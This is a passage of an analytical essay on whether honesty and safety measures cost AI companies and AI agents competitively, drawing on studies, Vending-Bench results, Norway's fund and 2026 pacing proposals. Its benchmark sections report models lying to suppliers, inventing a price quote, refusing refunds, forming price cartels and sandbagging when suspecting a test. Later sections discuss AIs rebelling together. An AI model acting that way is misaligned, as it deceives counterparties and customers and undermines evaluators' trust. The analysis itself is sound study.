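In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training language models to compete makes them less honest. They had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

A model wrote two pitches for each product, and 20 simulated customers with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitches. Training usually worked better when the model also learned to predict what the customers had thought of each pitch. The trained model then competed against the untrained version on products not used in training, and another AI checked both models' pitches for false claims.

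The table shows the results for that version. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate rose above 50%, the rate expected if both models were equally persuasive.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | False claims before training | False claims after | Most of the gain that extra false claims could explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% of messages | 2.6% | 5% |
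| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% | 69% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% | 27% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% | 50% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% | 42% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% | none |

In five of the six cases the models became less truthful, despite instructions to stick to the facts. But false claims can't explain most of Llama's gain with sales pitches. The last column is calculated as if every additional false message turned a certain defeat into a certain victory. Even on that assumption, the rise of 0.3 percentage points in Llama's false pitches would explain about a twentieth of its gain. The rest came from better salesmanship, or from exaggeration too vague for the checker to detect. (One trained model wrote that a watch case was made from "high-quality materials", which the product description didn't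 mention.) On social media, Llama won more often while making fewer false claims.

The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. Deceptive marketing rose 5.7% in the run where sales rose 6.3 points, and 14% in the run where sales rose 5.9 points. The 14% is a relative increase, from 2.3% of pitches to 2.6%.

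Tests with human participants supported the gain in sales. They preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. The rise in dishonesty was less consistent. El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described only by characteristics such as age, education and income. The models won by more on average in all three tasks, and misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language again became more common, but false claims in the election task did not increase on average.

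The experiment lacks a comparison crucial to the dispute between Critch and Christiano, because no model was both trained to win and penalized for lying. If such a model had won less often than the others, the difference would have measured the competitive disadvantage of honesty, at least in this small market. El and Zou suggest something similar for future work, using the checker during training to suppress bad behavior.

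The results do support Critch's idea of drift. A company that trains its sales model on whatever sells may end up with a less honest model, even if nobody asked for one. This gives reason to expect competition to weaken values, but it doesn't show that a company would lose much business by keeping its model honest.

### Honest and dishonest shopkeepers

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI model runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It starts with $500, pays $2 a day for the site, finds wholesalers and haggles with them by email. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Under its instructions, only its final bank balance counts. If ruthlessness were very profitable in this business, the worst-behaved models should end up with the most money.

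The table gives average balances from runs in which each model had no competitors. The notes on conduct also cover the "arena", a version in which several models run vending machines at the same location. These notes come mostly from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or had clearly made the number up on purpose.

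| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in every arena game |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
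| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

The model that never lied earned the most, about 8% more than GPT-6 Sol. But it cost $810 in fees to run for the year, compared with $104 for GPT-6 Sol. After subtracting those fees, its lead was less than 3%.

A single lie can still save money. In one run, Opus 5.5 was buying sodas at $1.35 each, and its supplier refused to give it a discount. The model then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price, which was 26% below the real one. An equally skilled model that refused to lie might have kept paying $1.35 unless it found another way to lower the price. According to Andon Labs, the top models do well because they work steadily all year and get good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers.

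The cost of refunds is easier to measure. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* gives the total refunds from six arena games. Opus 5 refunded $8.54, and in one game it reasoned that it could ignore customers' emails because there was no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. That is about $109 a game, or a little over 1% of the $9,619 that GPT-5.6 Sol averages when it has no competitors. The best score on the benchmark has been rising by about $820 a month, so the refunds cost GPT-5.6 Sol about four days' worth of that increase per game.

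Comparisons between models can point either way, because the models differ in skill as well as honesty. Opus 4.7, which invented quotes and paid no refunds, averaged $10,937 on its own, 45% more than GPT-5.5. But when the two competed at the same location, GPT-5.5 made more money while refunding every customer. (It did take part in price cartels.)

*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026), subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier models, largely stopped deceiving its suppliers, and earned less. Its honesty may not explain the lower earnings, because it also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, a test with no suppliers to deceive. It may have been less capable at some of these tasks.

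The same problem affects the comparison between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and earned $1,947 less, but that difference comes from games without competitors, where neither model could have formed a cartel. The difference is also smaller than the $2,094 margin Andon Labs gives for Opus 5's average.

Honesty also varied between releases. Less than two weeks after the post about Opus 4.8, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 had returned to the old tactics. It lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. A company evidently can't assume that the model after an honest one will also be honest, so part of the overhead may recur with each release.

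Some models also suspect that the shop isn't real. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th. It remembered details from a paper about the benchmark and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of a test. It bargained weakly and placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices. Its low score is therefore weak evidence of how much a model loses by keeping to good values. A model that suspects a test may also behave better than it would in a real business.

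A more useful experiment would run the same model many times and forbid lying in half of the runs. Until somebody does that, Vending-Bench is evidence against a very large advantage from dishonesty, because skill matters much more. For example, the best Grok model went from $35 to $10,537 in a few releases. The benchmark can't rule out an advantage of a few percent, which would matter if it compounded. It also doesn't cover most of what Critch was worried about, because no model had to wait for human approval or give up resources that people needed to live.

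### What safety measures take out of a model

AI companies can avoid the problem of unequal skill by comparing two versions of the same model, one with a safety measure and one without. This is the most direct way to measure an alignment tax, though it measures lost test performance rather than lost customers or growth.

Researchers have found such losses in small experiments. El and Zou cite 2025 work by Kaczér and colleagues on ways to stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned during further training. One method, which penalizes the model for moving too far from its original behavior, reduced the misalignment, but the model also performed worse.

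Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, made a similar comparison on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it was about to release. It removed cyberattack material from the model's training while keeping general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and a similar version without the safety measures scored 90.5%, The Indian Express reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The filtered version therefore missed 19% of the available score, twice the 9.5% missed by the other version.

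The improvement between releases was much larger than this loss. The previous model had scored 33%, according to The Next Web (October 2026), so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had on this test.

Moonshot's competitive loss could be much smaller than the loss on the test, because it deliberately removed the skill that the test measures. A customer who wants accounting software may never notice, though a security company that uses AI to find holes in clients' systems probably would, and might choose another model. Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that K3.1 Pro still led a general ranking of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, in early December. We don't know whether the unfiltered version would have led by more.

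It is also unclear how much of this was a sacrifice for values. Moonshot said it didn't want its downloadable models to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and a company can't take back such a model once people have copied it. But the Chinese government had just proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware. If rules like that applied to all of Moonshot's competitors, removing the material might not put Moonshot behind any of them.

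### Anthropic's six weeks

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded in December with a model of the delay's effect. Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by two to three days.

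The estimate of two to three days is for how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, not how much ground Anthropic loses to companies that didn't wait. If OpenAI was going to build the first dangerous system anyway, Anthropic's delay would not postpone that system at all, even if half of Anthropic's customers left in the meantime. But if every leading company had agreed to wait six weeks, dangerous capabilities might have arrived much later, and Anthropic might have lost nothing relative to the others.

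The delay formula gives a rough estimate of the possible loss. If Anthropic stood completely still for six weeks while an equally large rival grew at a rate of one doubling per year, Anthropic would end up about 8% smaller than the rival. A delay of two to three days would leave it only about half a percent smaller, so mistaking six weeks for two to three days would understate the loss by a factor of about 15.

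Even the 8% is only an illustration. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. The loss could also be larger than the formula gives if customers who leave for a better model don't come back, or smaller if better security prevents a theft or an accident that would have set Anthropic back more than six weeks. To measure the loss, we would have to know how Anthropic would have done without the delay. The new training run isn't due to start until January 2027, so there are no results yet.

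Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. If Anthropic and a competitor would both otherwise double in size every year, but Anthropic stopped growing entirely for 14 days per doubling, the competitor would be 1.4 times Anthropic's size after growing 10,000-fold. The loss should be much smaller in practice, because the wait affects only one use of the model.

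### Competition among people

There is more evidence about people than about AI companies, but much of it is about a different question. Huber and colleagues, in *Competition and Moral Behavior* (2023), combined 45 experimental designs by independent research teams to test whether competition makes people behave worse. On average it did, but only slightly, and the results varied considerably between designs. That variation is a good reason not to rely too heavily on any single experiment, including El and Zou's.

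Huber and colleagues studied how competition affects people's values, whereas Critch and Christiano disagreed about how a competitor's values affect its growth. If competition makes people a little less moral, that could be because bad behavior gives them an advantage, or because they wrongly believe it does. The experiments were also short, and no decent participant went out of business, so a slight average effect is compatible with a strong effect over many rounds in which the least scrupulous companies keep growing.

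### Investors who refuse to own some companies

Investment returns are a closer measure of the disputed advantage, because they compound and investors record them for decades. If unethical companies are better investments, an investor who avoids them will gradually fall behind one who doesn't.

In *The Price of Sin* (2009), Hong and Kacperczyk found that shares in American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies had earned higher returns than shares in comparable companies. They attributed this to pension funds and other institutions avoiding the shares to protect their reputations, which kept prices low and let investors who were willing to own them buy the same profits for less money.

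Blitz and Fabozzi offered a different explanation in *Sin Stocks Revisited* (2017). The companies in question tended to be very profitable and to invest cautiously, and shares in companies like that have done well in other industries too. Once Blitz and Fabozzi took this into account, the extra return disappeared. An investor with scruples could have earned about as much from equally profitable companies that sold something else. (Companies that invest cautiously are also an odd fit for the production web, where the dangerous firms are the ones that expand as fast as they can.)

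Norway's sovereign wealth fund, worth about $2.3 trillion, publishes an estimate of how much its ethical exclusions cost it. For years it excluded some companies for what they made, such as tobacco or parts for nuclear weapons, and others for how they behaved. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2025* compares the fund's share index since 2006 with the same index without any exclusions.

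| Reason for exclusion | Effect on annual return | Effect on total return since 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | −0.04 points | −3.51 points |
| Conduct | +0.01 points | +1.10 points |
| All exclusions | −0.03 points | −2.42 points |

Most of the loss came from excluding weapons manufacturers. At least in this period, excluding companies for bad conduct slightly increased the fund's value, and excluding those that had caused severe environmental damage helped the most.

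These results depend on the years chosen. *Norway’s $1 trillion wealth fund earned less money due to ethical considerations* (Arab News) reports an earlier estimate of a total loss of 1.6 points between 2006 and 2017. A few good years for arms makers or bad years for polluters could change the figure noticeably.

Over the 10,000-fold growth in Christiano's example, the exclusions would reduce the fund's share by about 4%. Christiano's actor, which invests 95% of its income against an average of 99%, loses 31%. The 4% figure assumes that the index returns about 7% a year, so that growing 10,000-fold takes 133 years. We inferred that return from the loss over 20 years. Losing 0.03 percentage points a year for that long leaves the index about 0.6% smaller than it would have been, which equals 2.42% of the original investment only if the index roughly quadrupled.

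This real example of ethical overhead is therefore about an eighth as damaging as the hypothetical one Christiano used to argue that overhead matters little. That would support his argument if the conversion were reliable, but there are several reasons to be careful with it.

Nobody knows how the loss would change with faster growth. If returns rose to 50% a year, 10,000-fold growth would take roughly two decades instead of 133 years. The fund would then lose only about half a percent of its share if the yearly loss stayed at 0.03 percentage points, but it would still lose 4% if the yearly loss rose in proportion to returns.

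It could also rise much faster than that. Weapons and tobacco were a small part of the world economy after 2006, and the fund could own the technology companies that grew the most. In a takeoff, the fastest-growing companies might be those that had stopped asking humans for approval, or that made autonomous weapons. If refusing to own them reduced the fund's return from 50% to 45%, it would lose more than half of its share over 10,000-fold growth. We can't estimate how likely that is from past returns on tobacco shares.

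The fund's figures also measure what an owner loses by selling shares, not what a company loses by behaving better. When the fund sells its shares in a mining company, somebody else buys them and the mine keeps operating. To meet the fund's standards, the mining company might have to close a profitable pit or build an expensive treatment plant. The fund's accounts don't include those costs, but costs of this kind would decide whether a careful company could keep up with a careless one.

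Keeping these values cost the fund little money, but they still came under political pressure. In 2025 the Trump administration criticized the fund for selling its shares in Caterpillar, whose bulldozers were used in Gaza and the West Bank. A few weeks later, Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while a commission reviewed the rules. In October 2026 the commission recommended letting the fund buy shares in Boeing, Airbus, Lockheed Martin and other Western companies it had excluded for helping to make nuclear weapons, as HotNews.ro reported in *Norvegia pregătește schimbări majore pentru fondul său suveran*. Parliament has yet to decide.

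Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister who asked for the review, pointed to the worsening security situation and Norway's dependence on NATO's nuclear weapons. He wasn't trying to recover 0.04 points a year. This resembles Critch's story of the two powers, in which B copies A′ because its leaders fear falling behind in a conflict. The Norwegian case is much milder, and many people would say helping allies defend themselves is a human value too. But it suggests that actors may give up an ethical rule long before its cost would make them lose.

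## Whether agreements and taxes can cancel the advantage

A government could make a full reinvestor and a human-values actor grow at the same speed by taxing away the difference in what they reinvest. If the faster actor invests s₁ of its income and the slower one s₂, the tax has to take

1 − s₂/s₁

of the faster actor's reinvested returns, and the money must not find its way back to that actor. The tax can be lower if the government gives the money to the slower actor, which will reinvest part of it. The table shows both cases, assuming in the last column that the two actors are the same size.

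| Investment rates | Tax if neither actor gets the money | Tax if the slower actor gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 99% and 95% | 4% | 2% |
| 100% and 80% | 20% | 11% |
| 100% and 48% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% and 25% | 75% | 60% |

The tax also has to fall more heavily on the faster actor. If both pay the same rate and the government keeps the money, the economy takes longer to grow 10,000-fold, but when it gets there the two actors own the same shares as they would have without the tax.

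Christiano was referring to the first row when he said that existing taxes already do more than this, and he wondered what had happened to them in the production web. He gave no figures, and his point applies better to today's economy than to an automated one. Trammell and Patel note that governments tax capital income at much lower rates than wages, probably because capital can move abroad. Full automation would eliminate wages and leave governments with capital income, which they already find hardest to tax.

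### Capital that moves abroad

Christiano guessed that Critch was imagining low-tax countries outgrowing the others, and replied that this would happen even more slowly than high savers outgrow low savers. He is right if capital doesn't move between countries, because a country that loses 4% of its growth to a tax then falls behind an untaxed one no faster than Christiano's 95% investor falls behind the average.

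But investors can build their next factory in the untaxed country rather than wait for it to outgrow the other one. In an example from Trammell and Patel, an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If the investor then puts all new investment into the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade at a 5% return, or in less than a year at a 100% return.

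They give two more reasons to expect capital to become more mobile. Factories now have to be near skilled workers, but robots can work anywhere. New technology may also let factories operate at sea or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction.

Other countries can punish a tax haven today at little cost to themselves because its economy is small, but with full automation it might not stay small. In the extreme case, a haven that started with 1% of the world's capital and attracted all new investment would have half of it by the time the world's capital doubled. No real country could build ports and power plants that fast, but the example shows why other countries would need to act early. Trammell and Patel warn that a successful haven could eventually threaten the countries that wanted to sanction it.

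Land can't move abroad, so a tax on natural resources avoids the problem. But the tax can't raise more than the resources earn, which is about 5% of world income. That would be enough for the first row of the table but far too little for the last.

A tax on consumption does less to discourage saving, but it is poorly suited to cancelling the advantage, because a human-values actor would pay it whenever it bought food or medicine for people, while a full reinvestor would never pay it. A minimum spending rule would work better. If everyone had to spend at least 5% of their income, nobody could invest more than 95%, and Christiano's gap would disappear. Trammell and Patel suggest such a rule for individuals and compare it to a 100% tax on saving above some level. The government would have to define what counts as spending, since a company could classify a new data center as a staff benefit.

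High taxes would also slow the growth of the country that imposed them. If its taxes reduced everyone's growth to that of a 25% investor, the country would grow less than sixfold while an untaxed rival grew 1,000-fold. It could avoid this by reinvesting the revenue in a public fund, but voters would then have to go years without spending the money.

Trammell and Patel still want a steep, progressive tax on capital, because they see almost no other way to limit inequality after automation. They think the tax would need strong international coordination, and that coordination will probably become harder. Their "tenuous hope" is that AI will be good at catching countries that cheat and at making threats of punishment believable.

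### Shulman's great powers

Shulman thought in 2021 that the necessary coordination was readily achievable. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan then produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. AI and computing were even more concentrated. He argued that a bargain among so few actors was feasible, and that they could sacrifice a lot and still stay ahead of everyone else.

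His figures support the second claim, at least against small rivals. An actor with 1% of the world economy is about 31 times smaller than the American-led bloc. If looking after people slowed the bloc's growth by a tenth, the small actor's economy would have to double 49 times to catch up. Even if it slowed the bloc's growth by half, catching up would take about ten doublings. China, however, would need only three doublings in that case, so the bloc could accept such a large slowdown only if China accepted it too.

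Shulman argued that governments would want to control the race, as long as their AI systems were aligned well enough not to lie about an approaching catastrophe. AI advisers would tell each country's leaders that an uncontrolled race would kill them and everyone else. Governments regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons. Shulman compared this motive to the one that has kept nuclear powers from destroying each other, and contrasted it with climate policy, which depends more on altruism.

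He made one exception, for small companies or countries that might match the great powers in AI or weapons before anyone could stop them. Capital flight is one way this could happen, and it would undermine his calculation, which relies on small actors staying small for a long time.

### Steps too small to bargain over

This argument doesn't apply to Critch's story of the two powers, because the leaders notice the danger too late to bargain over it. He estimated at least a 10% chance this century of such a race to the bottom, in which two or more cultures gradually give up control over their technology and let its economic activity become less safe, until everyone dies against their will. He put the chance of a unipolar takeover at about 3% at most. Both estimates were well below what he would have said three years earlier, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad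 outcomes and governments were putting more pressure on technology companies.

Critch asked Shulman for a percentage too, but Shulman didn't give one. He granted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He also thought it quite possible that AI systems from several companies or countries would rebel together, for instance because someone had gained an edge by skipping the alignment tax. So the two men could have assigned similar probabilities to some disasters. They disagreed about the cause, because Shulman believed reasonably effective alignment would remove most of the risk.

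Whether honest advisers would be enough depends partly on what leaders ask them. Suppose a minister asks whether dropping one approval rule will endanger the country. The truthful answer may be no, and it may be no for each of the next hundred rules. To learn of any combined danger, the minister would have to ask about all the rules together or have an adviser that raises the matter unasked. An AI that is loyal only in that it answers questions accurately could let its government drift into Critch's scenario. Shulman presumably had in mind an adviser that would also volunteer warnings.

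Another commenter described how honest AI advisers might start a war that nobody can stop. Leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that are good at many things but bad at bargaining, and the systems commit to instant retaliation while sincerely assuring the leaders that this is safe. Shulman doubted that an AI powerful enough to be given such authority would be so bad at forecasting the result. The commenter was less sure that leaders would check, since a system that beats them at everything else may look competent at this too.

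### Letting the AIs work out the deal

Critch wanted more researchers to study how AI systems can bargain and cooperate. Kosoy replied that this research might be unnecessary if each AI did what its principal wanted, because people could then ask the AIs to design the cooperation. Even an AI built without the ability to cooperate would have a reason to acquire it if it saw a small chance that others would too.

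Becoming cooperative can benefit an AI even if it has only a small chance of meeting another cooperative AI. Suppose an AI gives up 1 unit of value to rebuild itself so that it cooperates with others that have done the same and defends itself against the rest. If two such AIs gain 100 units each by working together, the change is worth making whenever the chance of meeting another is above 1%. This assumes each AI can verify how the other works. Otherwise, an AI could pretend to have changed and exploit those that had.

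Shulman made a similar point, and added that the more important coordination problems come earlier, between the humans developing the AI. Kosoy's argument is therefore less reassuring about the start of a takeoff. If companies drop their check-ins before they have an AI that is both trustworthy and good at diplomacy, such an AI may arrive too late to negotiate for them.

Good negotiators also can't reach every deal. Rivals that want resources for later use gain from agreeing not to burn them, but a locust doesn't mind burning them. It might agree not to race in exchange for a larger share of the territory, but that deal would make it stronger, because it would enter the next contest with everything it had saved.

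Even among rivals that aren't locusts, an equalizing tax is harder to agree on than an arms treaty, because a treaty can leave both sides richer while the tax takes away one side's lead. A full reinvestor would accept the tax only if refusing left it worse off, for example because the others would stop trading with it or attack it. Canceling the advantage therefore depends less on bargaining skill than on whether those who want to cancel it are strong enough to insist. That favors acting early, while they still own most of the world.

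### The pacing proposals of 2026

By 2026, people at the leading AI companies were describing their situation much as Critch had described the one his boards faced. In July, more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

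Signing the statement committed nobody to slowing down. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* pointed out that it asked for preparations, not a change of pace. Some signatories had doubts. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the statement, while Meta declined to comment. The statement is good evidence that insiders feel the competitive pressure, but it only weakly suggests that they would make sacrifices to relieve it.

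Anthropic's proposals come closer to specifying how much delay a company would accept. Anthropic itself waits 14 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next one, but Amodei wants the law to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. He considers self-regulation inadequate because a single company that didn't comply could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. So Anthropic is willing to accept a delay four to six times as long if its competitors must accept it too.

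If two competing companies both waited, neither would gain on the other. But if one stopped growing for 60 to 90 days per doubling while its rival doubled every year without stopping, then by the delay formula the rival would be about four to six times as large by the time it had grown 10,000-fold. Real losses would be much smaller, because the proposed wait exempts safety work and a company can keep selling its existing models.

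Chinese companies would not be bound by an American law. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, reports his estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a new generation of AI appeared every six months, and the wait stopped all American progress for two to three months each time, the lead would be gone after two to six generations. The lead would last longer if Chinese companies depend on copying American models, because the wait would leave them less to copy.

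Amodei proposes slowing China down too. He wants Congress to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and to block China's remote access to data centers, The National reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). These controls would act like a tax on the rival that doesn't bear the overhead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

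He also believes that good conduct can make up for the overhead it adds. When people take a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If this works, better staff offset part of the overhead. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Anthropic also draws its competitors into a race to build superintelligence, which is a bad trade if the practices they copy are inadequate.

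OpenAI's proposal is vaguer. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. They argue that companies need shared standards so that caution doesn't put any of them at a competitive disadvantage, which is almost exactly Critch's concern. But they don't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. According to Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*, Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

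Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing such limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* says developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could monitor AI behavior well enough. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already raised the possibility of a collective cap on how fast frontier AI improves each year.

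A cap like that could partly substitute for an equalizing tax. If a company that invests 95% can already reach the permitted level, one that invests 99% gains no AI capability from the extra money. But it could still spend that money on more chips or factories, so its wealth would keep growing faster. None of these proposals would tax reinvestment or require anyone to spend money on people, so they don't address the savings gap. They address delay and caution, where Critch's case is strongest.

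New AI laws face political resistance. After Amodei made his first appeal in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed it, President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, 2026, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). The Speaker of the House said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. Later that month Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Eleven weeks after Amodei's appeal, there were still no new laws (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

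The same column quotes the presidential adviser David Sacks, who called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford its fixed costs and small ones can't. A rule that costs every company $50 million a year would take all the income of a company that makes $50 million, but only 0.1% if it makes $50 billion. Amodei's plan partly avoids this problem because it would apply only to frontier companies. But a joint delay tends to preserve the current ranking, so whoever is ahead has a selfish reason to propose it.

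Others think the plan asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, responded, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

These events count against one part of Critch's story. The heads of rival companies noticed the race while they still had the power to slow it, and discussed it in public. His more general prediction, that they would fail to reach a binding agreement, has held up so far. But this isn't yet a fair test of Shulman's argument, because he assumed that governments would believe they faced destruction, and the American president has said the opposite. The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which requires neither to give up any growth.
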